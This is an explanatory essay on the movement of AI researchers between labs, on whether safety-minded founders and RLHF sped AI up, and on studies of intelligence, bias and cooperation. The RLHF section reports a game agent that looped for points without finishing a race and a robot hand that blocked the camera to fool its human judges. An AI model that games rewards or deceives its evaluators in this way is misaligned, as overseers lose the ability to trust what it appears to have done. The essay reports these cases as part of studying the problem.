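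The best-known departures came in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Google's Gemini models whose rewritten code had made the transformer work, left for OpenAI. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of his start-up's team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes, left for Anthropic the same week, and two AlphaFold colleagues followed him. In August, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three other prominent researchers left to start a company.

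The ratio of people joining to people leaving makes the decline look worse than it was. It falls when more people leave, but also when a company grows more slowly, and at two to one DeepMind was still growing. If two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind gained about 31 specialists in language models, or in systems that also handle images and sound, for every 19 it lost. Nolan describes a net loss in language models because these specialists made up 19.2 percent of those who left in the past year and 15.6 percent of those who joined. The quality of the experts may have fallen, but Zeki's counts can't show whether it did.

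Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth on the rebuilt index in October, with a score of 50. A day later Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, available only to selected users, first, nine points above Argon. By mid-November the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models were ahead again and Google was third. A laboratory could evidently lose people of Shazeer's standing and still produce a model at or near the top a few months later.

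That doesn't mean Google could do without them. Shazeer helped lead Gemini until June, so models released in October probably still benefited from his work. Meta took about ten months to go from its hiring campaign to a first model. If losses take as long to show as gains, the effects of the 2026 departures won't be clear until well into 2027. Google also kept its chips, data and thousands of other researchers.

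When a researcher moves from one leading laboratory to another, the first laboratory's loss mostly offsets the second's gain. OpenAI gained Shazeer and Google lost him, so AI as a whole sped up only if he could do more at OpenAI, or if his knowledge of Google's methods helped OpenAI advance beyond what either company had achieved. Some of what companies do to protect their position may even slow the field. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepMind had begun to hold back some strategically sensitive papers for six months to stop competitors from using them. The people at Zeki think this also made DeepMind less attractive to researchers, who had joined partly to publish.

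Anthropic is a more plausible case of talent raising the pace, because it built some of the best models while it was gaining people fastest. A quarter of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went there. But METR tentatively attributed most of the speed-up it estimated to AI assistance, leaving about a fifth for all other causes, including hiring. The split is uncertain, and the AI assistance may have been so useful because gifted people were using it.

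### DeepSeek and xAI

The Chinese company DeepSeek is evidence that a laboratory may not need famous researchers. In January 2025 its R1 model roughly matched o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the team behind an earlier model was all local, with nobody who had returned from overseas. He described a staff of recent graduates, doctoral students and people a few years out of university. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution later traced about 200 people who wrote the company's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work.

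These people were young and little known, but DeepSeek recruited heavily from China's best universities, which select students by very competitive examinations. The case therefore suggests that a team can get close to the front without experience at the leading American laboratories, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a team could do so without high ability. DeepSeek also had plenty of chips for a start-up, because the hedge fund that owned it had bought about 10,000 advanced ones before the United States restricted exports.

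DeepSeek has never led the field, and in October 2026 it was well behind. Its V4.1 Flash was among the best models with downloadable weights on the rebuilt index, but scored 33 to the leader's 58. Yet DeepSeek may have done more to speed up AI than its rank suggests, because it published its methods, which every laboratory could use, including the leader. Other laboratories widely adopted a reinforcement learning technique that it described in 2024.

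Elon Musk's company xAI adds little evidence. Half of its 12 founders had left by February 2026, but it merged with SpaceX that month and was building huge data centres, so nobody can separate the effect of the departures from everything else that changed.

### What pay reveals

Pay is some evidence of how much better the best researchers are, since employers know more about them than outsiders do, but it doesn't settle the question. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) roughly estimates that star researchers earn more than $30 million a year. That is more than ten times what most of their colleagues at the leading laboratories earn and hundreds of times a typical postdoctoral salary of about $50,000. Both ratios are far larger than the factor of 3.7 that the AI Futures forecasters assume for research taste.

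Epoch AI explains the gap with what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. A small advantage earns a large premium when one person's work reaches a huge market and several slightly worse people can't replace them. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds and received far more than the runner-up. AI meets both conditions, because the same few models serve about a billion people and a laboratory can run only so many large experiments. If it can run ten at a time, a star might get useful insights from three and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers may produce the same two insights again, so the laboratory will pay a lot for the third.

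Employers also pay star researchers for things other than taste. Stars know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run, and many of them manage large teams. Axios adds that one or two important hires can attract others, and that a departure can lead to more. All of this is worth money to an employer, whether or not it improves the world's most advanced model.

A researcher can be worth a great deal to a company without speeding up overall progress. Suppose two companies are racing for a market worth $100 billion, and one researcher would raise their employer's chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point. Each company could sensibly pay $100 million to have that person, even if the winning system would arrive on the same day either way.

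## Did people who entered AI to make it safe speed it up?

Some of the people who most shaped today's AI companies entered the field because they feared AI. They started and funded laboratories, and developed a training method that made chatbots useful. Their attempt to make AI safe may therefore be one reason AI advanced so quickly. That depends on whether others would have funded these companies or found this method, and how much later.

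### Yudkowsky and DeepMind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to bring about superhuman AI sooner. Within a few years he decided that such a system could kill everyone unless somebody first worked out how to give it the right goals, and the institute turned to that problem. His hundreds of essays drew mathematically gifted readers to the problem. From 2006 the institute also ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference where people could talk openly about human-level AI, a subject most academics then avoided.

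Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke at the summit in August 2010, shortly before starting DeepMind. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines, and in 2011 he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". The Spectator's *The end is nigh* notes that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. The funder, the investor Peter Thiel, also supported the institute. According to Cade Metz's history *Genius Makers*, Thiel provided about £1.4 million, most of DeepMind's first round of funding.

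On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get money when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter that reproduced the remark, read it as a retort, since Yudkowsky had recently blamed people like Altman for humanity's coming doom. Altman had an interest in describing his most prominent critic as a founding influence, but he was also in a good position to know why he had started OpenAI.

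Yudkowsky agrees that OpenAI did enormous harm, but he blames Elon Musk, its other main founder. In 2021 he wrote that nothing else Musk had done could make up for how badly OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". In his view, the few people who took the danger seriously had begun to cooperate, and Musk turned the matter into a contest over who would own the technology.

DeepMind would probably have existed without Yudkowsky. Legg had worked for a start-up trying to build general AI around 2000, and Hassabis had already founded a games company. Few investors would have backed them in 2010, but money was easy to find after AlexNet. In December 2012 Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid against one another for the tiny company that Hinton had formed with his two AlexNet students. So the introduction to Thiel probably saved DeepMind two years at most. Neither AlexNet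 nor the transformer came from DeepMind, and its greatest influence on the pace of AI before 2020 may have been alarming the people who started OpenAI.

### OpenAI as an alternative to Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. That summer the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which developed arguments close to Yudkowsky's, and both Musk and Altman recommended it. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei and Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of Yudkowsky's institute.

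Three months later Altman emailed Musk, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes their exchange. Altman thought that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" and thought he could recruit many of the 50 best researchers.

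Altman did plan for safety. He proposed giving researchers shares in unrelated start-ups, so that their wealth wouldn't depend on what they built. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, he promised bylaws that would require the board's approval before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

But the founders also distrusted particular people. Musk testified in 2026 that he had once asked Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, what would happen if AI wiped out humanity. According to Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026), Musk said Page replied that this would be fine so long as AI survived. According to Techyes' *Musk v altman proved that ai is led by the wrong people* (2026), both Musk and Altman testified that they had founded OpenAI to keep powerful AI away from the wrong owners. Keeping it from Google meant building it first, whereas a wish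 for safety alone would have let them go slowly. By February 2016 Musk was telling Greg Brockman that without the best people in the world "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of AI, takes the harsher view that the founders wanted power. Axios reported his view in *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026), after a jury found that Musk had sued too late and so never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

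Three weeks after OpenAI launched, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that giving away AI research, as the founders planned, could increase the danger. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for now "for recruitment purposes".

The emails are also unusually good evidence of what OpenAI's recruits would otherwise have done. Brockman listed their alternatives in February 2016. DeepMind had offered John Schulman $250,000 a year. Facebook had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba about $1.25 million. Ian Goodfellow, whom OpenAI was still trying to hire, earned $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock at Google. These people were already in AI and would have stayed in it. OpenAI often paid them less than its rivals would have, and won them partly by appealing to their consciences. When DeepMind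 prepared counteroffers just before the launch, Altman told Musk that the team felt DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

OpenAI's founding therefore mostly moved researchers between employers, though some could do more at OpenAI. Musk advised the team to look for people who hadn't finished their degrees "but are obviously brilliant", and Radford, a college dropout, joined in 2016. OpenAI may have brought about large text-generating models one or two years sooner, because it gave Radford freedom and bet early on GPT-3.

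It is less certain that OpenAI existed because of fears about safety. Rivalry with Google might have been enough to motivate Musk. But the mission helped recruit staff, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about AI, gave OpenAI $30 million. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj compares the episode to the case of Leo Szilard, the physicist who first kept quiet about the nuclear chain reaction and then pressed America to build the bomb when the Germans seemed to be building one. The essay suggests the parallel is imperfect, because it isn't obvious that OpenAI's founders faced a comparable rival. The founders thought they did, and Musk put DeepMind's chance of building a true general AI within two or three years at more than 10 percent, which was far too high.

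### Anthropic

Amodei became OpenAI's vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 (Council on Foreign Relations). He left with several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, Amodei left partly because he thought OpenAI wasn't paying enough attention to safety. In 2021, the Financial Times attributed the split to differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 (quoted in Matuschak, *Anthropic AI*). Amodei himself explained the departure in more personal terms, asking in a 2026 interview why anyone would argue with people whose vision they don't share and whom they don't trust (Business Today, 2026).

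Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky, led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million. People concerned about safety thus founded, and provided early money for, what became one of the three leading laboratories.

Anthropic had trained a version of its chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022 but at first let only a small group use it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic's caution delayed the public release of such chatbots by a few months at most.

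Anthropic probably affects the pace of AI more now than it did in its early years. Its founders could have done similar research at OpenAI in 2021, so their departure added few researchers to the field, but it created a company that could raise its own money, buy its own chips and put pressure on other AI companies. If its staff had stayed at OpenAI, they might have achieved Anthropic's recent speed-up there, but they would have had one fewer strong competitor to chase.

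### Human feedback

Safety researchers also changed how AI systems work. Paul Christiano, who won a silver medal for the United States at the 2008 International Mathematical Olympiad, led the development of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI, with colleagues there and at DeepMind. He wanted to train systems towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula.

OpenAI researchers had recently rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over. It scored about 20 percent more than human players without ever finishing the race. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues based the reward on human judgements instead of a formula. They showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was better. About 900 of these judgements, which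 took less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

OpenAI applied the method to a general-purpose language model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT. The training has three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each request, and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts the rankings. The predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so a lead of two points means an 88 percent chance.
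3. The model practises answering requests, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages it from drifting far from the model of step one, because the reward model is unreliable on text unlike any it has seen.

The penalty's strength, β, sets how far the scores can change the model. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to one. If β is 0.5, raising an answer's score by one point makes it about 7.4 times as likely relative to its rivals.

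OpenAI trained InstructGPT to do what people want, using about 40 contractors and less than 2 percent of the computation that had gone into GPT-3. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The training also made the models much easier to sell.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way. The company almost didn't release it, according to a Forbes report that Willison (2026) cites. Within weeks of its release, Google's management had declared a "code red", and in January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI. Willison also quotes an October 2022 email in which Altman told the board that one of OpenAI's plans would "discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and make it harder for new efforts to raise money, but ChatGPT had the opposite effect.

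Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people judge what it does, then train it to do what they judge good. He said researchers needed a working version of this before they could study the harder problem of supervising systems whose work people can't judge.

He also thought RLHF had done little to speed up AI. Imitation alone works nearly as well, he wrote, and the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that others would have developed it. He thought holding it back would have let people underestimate AI for longer, so progress would have been slower at first but more abrupt once they noticed what AI could do. In general, he expected safety researchers to contribute only a small part of total progress, because they are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed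 it up.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Christiano published this, was baffled that anyone could call RLHF unimportant just after ChatGPT came out. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replied that OpenAI already had a model trained by imitation that was only modestly worse. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because ordinary people could talk to it directly and hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since 2020. A version trained by imitating good conversations, he thought, would have had much the same effect.

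Christiano is probably right about the third step, reinforcement learning, but he is less convincing about the first two. OpenAI's imitation-trained model learned partly from answers that people had rated highly, so it too depended on the practice of collecting human judgements, which the safety team had built up. Without that team, OpenAI might have had neither version in 2022.

Other companies were close, though. Hassabis has since said that the leading laboratories had roughly equivalent systems at the time. Google had shown a conversational model in 2021 but did not release it. Noam Shazeer left Google that year and started Character.AI, which opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. The idea behind RLHF was older too, since computer scientists had trained simple agents from human judgements by 2008. Without RLHF, a chatbot would probably have caused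 a similar rush of investment within about a year.

Critics also doubt how much safer RLHF made AI. In the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, because the judges rewarded it when it appeared to be holding the ball. If chatbots also learn to fool their judges, RLHF makes them look safer than they are, and companies release them sooner. Christiano expected this problem and regarded RLHF as a first step towards better supervision. The better methods would have to arrive before systems became good enough at deceiving their judges for it to matter.

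The training methods developed for RLHF may have mattered more in the long run than ChatGPT did. AI labs later applied similar reinforcement learning to math and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and this produced the reasoning models behind the faster progress since 2024. Their experience with RLHF presumably made this easier. But DeepMind had been using reinforcement learning to master games since 2013, so even without RLHF, other people in the field would have known how to do it.

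### Where do safety recruits end up?

Founders and inventors are a small and unusual sample of the people who come to AI because of its dangers. The fullest figures on ordinary recruits come from MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers for several weeks. In 2025 Ryan Kidd, who helps run it, looked up the 292 people who had finished before that year and found current information for 242. About 80 percent worked on AI safety and about 10 percent on capabilities. Only around six of those working on capabilities were at a leading AI company.

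Even if all 50 untraced people had gone into capabilities, the share working on capabilities would be only about a quarter. MATS has an interest in reporting good results, but the conclusion that most of its alumni stay in safety seems well supported.

The effect of their work is harder to determine, because job titles don't show what kind of safety work someone does. Companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, employed about 27 percent of those in safety, or around 50 people. That is about twice as many as worked openly on capabilities. Some of them study how to detect deception in a model, which adds little to the model's abilities. Others do work more like RLHF, which makes a system both more obedient and more useful.

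Safety research also helps laboratories recruit. Lazzaro (2024) argues that the appeal of doing right by humanity helps employers compete for AI specialists, and that it might even help the American government, which can't match private salaries. A laboratory with a respected safety team can attract able people who would otherwise avoid the industry, and some of them will end up improving its models.

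The charity 80,000 Hours has become more guarded about jobs at the big AI laboratories. Its 2018 guide for engineers entering safety work treated those laboratories as natural places to go. Catherine Olsson, who wrote the guide, later joined Anthropic. By mid-2024 the charity's job board listed only safety-related jobs at OpenAI.

Counting people also understates the effect of the rare person who starts a company. Sutskever helped to lead OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, then left in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which aims to build such a system. In 2025 three researchers left Epoch AI, which had relied heavily on donors worried about AI, and started Mechanize. Their company builds practice environments for AI systems, with the goal of automating people's jobs. If one recruit in several hundred founds a company like Anthropic, that person could affect the pace of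 AI more than all the others together, yet would barely change the results of an alumni survey.

### How much acceleration, and was it worth it?

Altman and Yudkowsky agree that people worried about AI sped it up, though Altman was pleased and Yudkowsky horrified. The main evidence is OpenAI. If it brought large language models forward by one or two years, and there was an even chance that nobody would have founded anything like it without the fear of AI, then that fear sped them up by an expected six months to a year. ChatGPT's early success may add several months. Both estimates are guesses, and they partly count the same effect, because OpenAI's lead in 2020 helped it release ChatGPT in 2022.

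Yudkowsky's personal share in speeding up AI must be smaller than Altman suggested. Bostrom, Legg and others were making similar arguments, and Musk had his own quarrel with Google. Yudkowsky's influence on DeepMind also affected OpenAI only indirectly, by giving Google a laboratory for Musk and Altman to fear. If each of three links in such a chain had an even chance of forming without the person at the start, removing that person would break the chain only if none of the three formed anyway, which has a probability of one in eight. Yudkowsky also influenced OpenAI's founders directly, so the true probability is higher, but it is hard to defend the claim that he did "more than anyone else" when people like Radford and Sutskever built the systems.

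Those who think the effect was small point out that almost all of OpenAI's first researchers had other offers in AI, that Google had invented the transformer, and that several companies had chatbots by 2022. This is good evidence that AI wouldn't have been delayed by five or ten years without OpenAI. It's weaker evidence against a delay of one or two years, because Google had most of what it needed and still didn't act. Rivals were also building large language models partly because OpenAI's GPT-3 had worked, so their chatbots might have come later without it.

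Others accept that safety-minded people sped AI up but think it was worth it, because more careful people now lead the field. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, strongly opposed selling AI in 2019 because he feared what the incentives would do to the company. During the struggle over Altman's dismissal, Achiam (2023) wrote that Altman's record on safety was "far from perfect" but much better than the next most likely outcome. He disclosed that he stood to gain financially from the company.

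The laboratories' behavior gives this view some support. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to slow down automated AI development, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response. So many employees probably wouldn't have signed if the industry had never recruited people worried about AI. All the leading laboratories also have written policies for dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic was the first to publish one. But in *Two Anthropics*, Dubach doubts that Anthropic deserves the credit for its rivals' policies, because large laboratories under similar pressure from regulators might have written similar ones anyway.

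Google's behaviour before 2022 is a more serious problem for this view. OpenAI's founders wanted to protect the world from Google, yet Google kept its chatbot from the public until ChatGPT put it under pressure to compete. Google may have been protecting its reputation and search business rather than humanity, but its caution still slowed AI down. If Google had led alone, AI might have advanced more slowly, though with less safety research.

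Which matters more depends on how the newcomers changed the two dates in the earlier example, the date when somebody builds a dangerous system and the date when researchers learn to control it. In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that only about 400 people worldwide were working directly on the risk of an AI catastrophe. Most had come because of arguments like Yudkowsky's, and few others would have taken their places. The newcomers therefore probably advanced safety research by more years than capabilities. Whether that shortened the period of exposure depends on how much of the research will work on systems far more capable than today's, which nobody knows yet.

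### Jacob Tsimerman

OpenAI has hired an eminent academic for safety work before. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson joined in 2022, after readers of his blog asked what it would take to get him to work on AI safety. He expected to stay for a year, working mostly from Texas and keeping 30 percent of his time for his university, and then return to quantum computing. He stayed for two years and devised a way to mark ChatGPT's text so that software could detect it, but OpenAI hadn't released the method when he left.

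Tsimerman, the Fields medallist, has changed direction more sharply. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he predicted that AI would be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He had already stopped taking graduate students because he feared they would prepare for a career that might not exist. He described himself as intensely competitive. He said that beauty matters when mathematicians look at their subject from a distance, but up close "you just want to win". He wondered whether the work would mean as much if machines always won.

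However, his stated reasons for choosing OpenAI are about safety. He considers safety the most important question of our time, Rieger reports, and one he can best tackle from inside a laboratory. He thinks mathematicians can help explain how groups of AI agents behave, and can prove that complex systems won't act in ways nobody intended. He told Quanta that with stakes this high, "we need a very high level of assurance".

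Cohen (2026) reports in *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* that Tsimerman is taking leave from the University of Toronto, so he could go back. He also wants to use the formal language of mathematics to measure AI's progress and understand its decisions. Within days of announcing the move, he publicly welcomed the letter in which employees of his new company and its rivals asked for the means to slow AI down.

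## Do more intelligent people judge danger better or cooperate more?

Few outstanding mathematicians have followed Tsimerman into AI safety. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, lists reasons why human intelligence amplification might increase the danger from AI, and one reader's comment on it treats this kind of absence as evidence that "strategic competence" depends surprisingly little on intelligence. Strategic competence is roughly the skill of recognising which problems matter most and acting on them. The reader notes that about 11 million people would score higher than someone with an IQ of 145, and that nearly all of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are making no attempt to stop AI from destroying humanity. Ten years ago they might not have thought about it, but the reader finds that explanation less convincing now. If the reader is right, making more people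 brilliant would do little to improve humanity's judgement and might create harder problems for it to handle.

The reader also cites evidence about the people who do worry about AI. They took a long time to write down some very obvious strategic arguments, and they came late to the debate over whether to amplify human intelligence before building superhuman machines.

The figure of 11 million is probably too high, because it applies the average score in rich countries to the whole world. If the world average were 90, a rough guess from the same discussion, about a million people would score above 145. The argument is about as strong with either number.

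### Does the argument work?

Even if only a small share of very able people work on AI risk, ability could still matter, because the share among everyone else is smaller still. 80,000 Hours counted about 400 people working directly on the risk in 2022, or one in 20 million of humanity. If only 100 of them (a made-up figure) had IQs above 145, that would be one in 110,000 of the reader's 11 million people with such IQs, about 180 times the rate for humanity as a whole. This ratio wouldn't prove that able people see danger more clearly, though, because research groups hire for ability.

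People can also see a danger and work on something else. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Of those given a description of the alignment problem, 54 percent called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. In answer to another question, 70 percent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. Yet respondents did not generally think alignment was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Someone like Tao might agree with them, think other people are better suited to the work, or just prefer mathematics.

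Even if most of the smartest people judged the danger correctly, humanity could still behave foolishly, because those people might not be in charge. A participant in the discussion *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* says that millions of people are already smarter than Donald Trump or Sam Altman but don't hold their jobs.

The comment shows that high intelligence isn't enough to make people work on AI risk, but not that intelligence does little to help them judge the risk.

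### Ability as a multiplier

Another commenter replied that strategic competence, like philosophical skill, deep empathy, wisdom and the ability to organise large groups, requires high intelligence combined with other traits that nobody has identified yet. In the commenter's view, people with those traits achieve much more if they are also more intelligent, while those without them can partly compensate by being very clever and working very hard, but inefficiently.

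The reply is consistent with the facts in the comment. Suppose strategic competence requires both an IQ above 145 and an unrelated trait that one person in 10,000 has. Then 1,100 of the 11 million people with IQs that high would be competent and 99.99 percent would not, which matches what the reader noticed. But doubling the number of highly intelligent people would still double the number of competent ones.

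Whether extra intelligence makes someone more competent depends on how it combines with the other trait. If competence is the product of the two, a person who scores 3 for intelligence and 2 for the other trait has a competence of 6, and raising their intelligence to 4 raises it to 8. If competence is limited by the lower score, it stays at 2. In an essay, Benson-Tilsen mentions both possibilities for alignment research and describes the field as depending more than most technical work on patience, humility and a habit of looking for what could go wrong.

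We can't choose between the two formulas without a test of strategic competence, and nobody has one. *Strategic Intelligence* (Nagel, 2017) describes the closest experiment. It measured people's ability to solve abstract problems separately from their ability to anticipate what competitors would do and act first. The participants then competed for cash in a market designed to leave nobody with an advantage. Some still made far more than others, and both skills helped to explain why. Anticipating rivals thus seems partly distinct from solving puzzles, but a person can be excellent at beating rivals without ever asking whether the contest is dangerous.

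### Bias towards one's own side

Good judgement depends partly on avoiding myside bias, the tendency to evaluate evidence in favour of one's existing beliefs or one's own group. Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed experiments on this bias in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013) and concluded that its size has very little to do with intelligence.

In one of these experiments, American students read that a certain German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78 percent thought the United States should ban it. Other students read that the dangerous car was an American one, the Ford Explorer, and that Germany was considering a ban. About 51 percent thought Germany should ban it. The danger was identical, so the 27-point gap measures bias. The gap was about as large among students with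 high university entrance scores as among those with low ones.

An earlier study by Stanovich and West tested whether students' own habits and beliefs biased their judgment. For example, it compared how smokers and non-smokers judged a factual claim about smoking. Across eight such comparisons and more than 1,400 students, it found very little sign that more able students were less biased.

More able university students avoid many other reasoning errors more often than their classmates, so the narrow range of ability among university students can't be the whole explanation.

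Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters, Erica Dawson and Paul Slovic went further in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), suggesting that ability can make bias worse. They tested the numeracy of 1,111 American adults, meaning their skill with numbers, and showed some of them these results from an imaginary trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
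| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

In the table, 75 percent of the people who used the cream improved, compared with 84 percent of those who didn't. It is easy to conclude wrongly that the cream works, because the largest number in the table, 223, is the number of users who improved. Other participants saw the column headings swapped, so that the cream came out ahead. Most people got the problem wrong, and the more numerate did better.

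Kahan and his colleagues gave other participants the same numbers with new labels. The rows became cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, and the columns showed whether crime had fallen or risen. These participants did better when the right answer suited their politics. The advantage was about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and about 45 among the highly numerate. The researchers argued that everyone sees the tempting answer first, and people who like it stop there. Those who dislike it keep looking, but only the numerate among them find the calculation that shows it is wrong.

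Later studies cast doubt on the most striking part of this result. Paul Connor and colleagues gave 746 people in Western Europe a similar problem about immigration. Participants again did better when the correct answer suited their views, but the more numerate were not more polarised. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample.

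Looking harder at unwelcome evidence can also be rational. Someone with good reasons to think that gun bans fail should check a table that appears to show the opposite, just as a physicist should check a result that contradicts a well-tested law.

There is no good evidence that clever people are generally more biased than others. The more modest finding of Stanovich and colleagues, that cleverness offers little protection against bias, has held up better. In AI, this means that a gifted engineer who loves building new systems may be very good at finding flaws in arguments that those systems are dangerous, and a gifted safety researcher whose career depends on AI being dangerous may be equally good at finding flaws in reassuring arguments.

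### Not seeing an error and not looking for one

These experiments make more sense if we separate two ways of going wrong. One is lacking the skill to see an error. Many students accept the following argument because its conclusion is true: all living things need water, roses need water, so roses are living things. The conclusion doesn't follow, since the premises would still be true if roses were machines that needed water. People who are told to judge only the logic have good reason to look for a flaw, and more able people find it more often.

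Other people have the skill but don't want to use it. The students who were lenient towards the Ford Explorer could easily have asked themselves what they would think of a German car with the same record, but nothing in the question prompted them to. An IQ test measures how well people solve the problems they are given, not whether they ask such questions unprompted.

The remedies also differ. Teaching helps people who lack a skill, but it does less for people who would rather not know. They may need a reason to look, such as a reward for accuracy or a colleague whose job is to disagree. Brilliant hires bring a laboratory more of the skill, but they aren't necessarily more willing to find out that its product is unsafe.

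### Intelligence and cooperation

A laboratory that judges the danger correctly may still press ahead because it expects its rivals to. Economists study such problems with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, though both would be better off if neither did. When the same two people play repeatedly, cooperating can be the better choice, because a player who betrays the other in one round may lose their cooperation in later rounds.

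In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) tested whether intelligence affects cooperation. They gave participants a test of abstract patterns and divided them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups that were otherwise very similar. Group members then played repeated games with one another for money. In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, players earned 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both cheated. If only one cheated, that player earned 50 and the other earned 12. After each round, there was a 75 percent chance of another with the same partner.

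The more intelligent and less intelligent groups began with similar rates of cooperation. Cooperation then became almost universal in the more intelligent groups and declined in the others. The gap resulted from small but persistent differences in how people responded when a partner had cooperated.

The more intelligent players may have understood that cooperating was worth the risk. With a 75 percent chance of continuing after each round, a game lasts four rounds on average. Against a partner who cooperates until betrayed and then never again, steady cooperation earns 192 points on average (4 × 48), while cheating from the start earns 125 (50, then 25 in each of three more rounds). Against a partner who always cheats, cooperating in the first round and then cheating earns 87, while cheating from the start earns 100. Cooperating at first therefore risks 13 points to gain 67, and it is the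 better bet if there is more than a 16 percent chance that the partner will cooperate until betrayed.

Proto and colleagues also compared groups that differed in conscientiousness (being careful and reliable) and agreeableness (being kind and considerate). These traits affected cooperation in the expected direction, but their effect soon faded, whereas that of intelligence lasted. The more intelligent groups ended up cooperating more than the more conscientious or agreeable ones. This result challenges the view that character simply matters more than intelligence, because cooperation is where one would expect character to matter.

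But the more intelligent players were responding to incentives. When the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50 percent, the difference between the groups disappeared. By the same reasoning, cooperating was then worthwhile only if the partner was at least 38 percent likely to cooperate, which made it much riskier. Intelligence also mattered much less in games where players did not have to give up a gain now to avoid a loss later.

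A race to build AI may be closer to the shorter game. The participants played many games, lost little when a partner cheated, and learned after each round exactly what the partner had done. But a company can hide what it is training, and its managers may believe that whoever wins the race will never have to compete again. Intelligent managers who believe this could correctly conclude that they would gain more by not cooperating.

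People may also cooperate less when they know who is more intelligent. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell. More intelligent players placed less trust in partners with lower intelligence scores. In another game, two players had to coordinate on one of two outcomes, but each preferred a different one. When the stakes of that disagreement were small, the more intelligent players tried to force their preferred outcome, and coordination fell.

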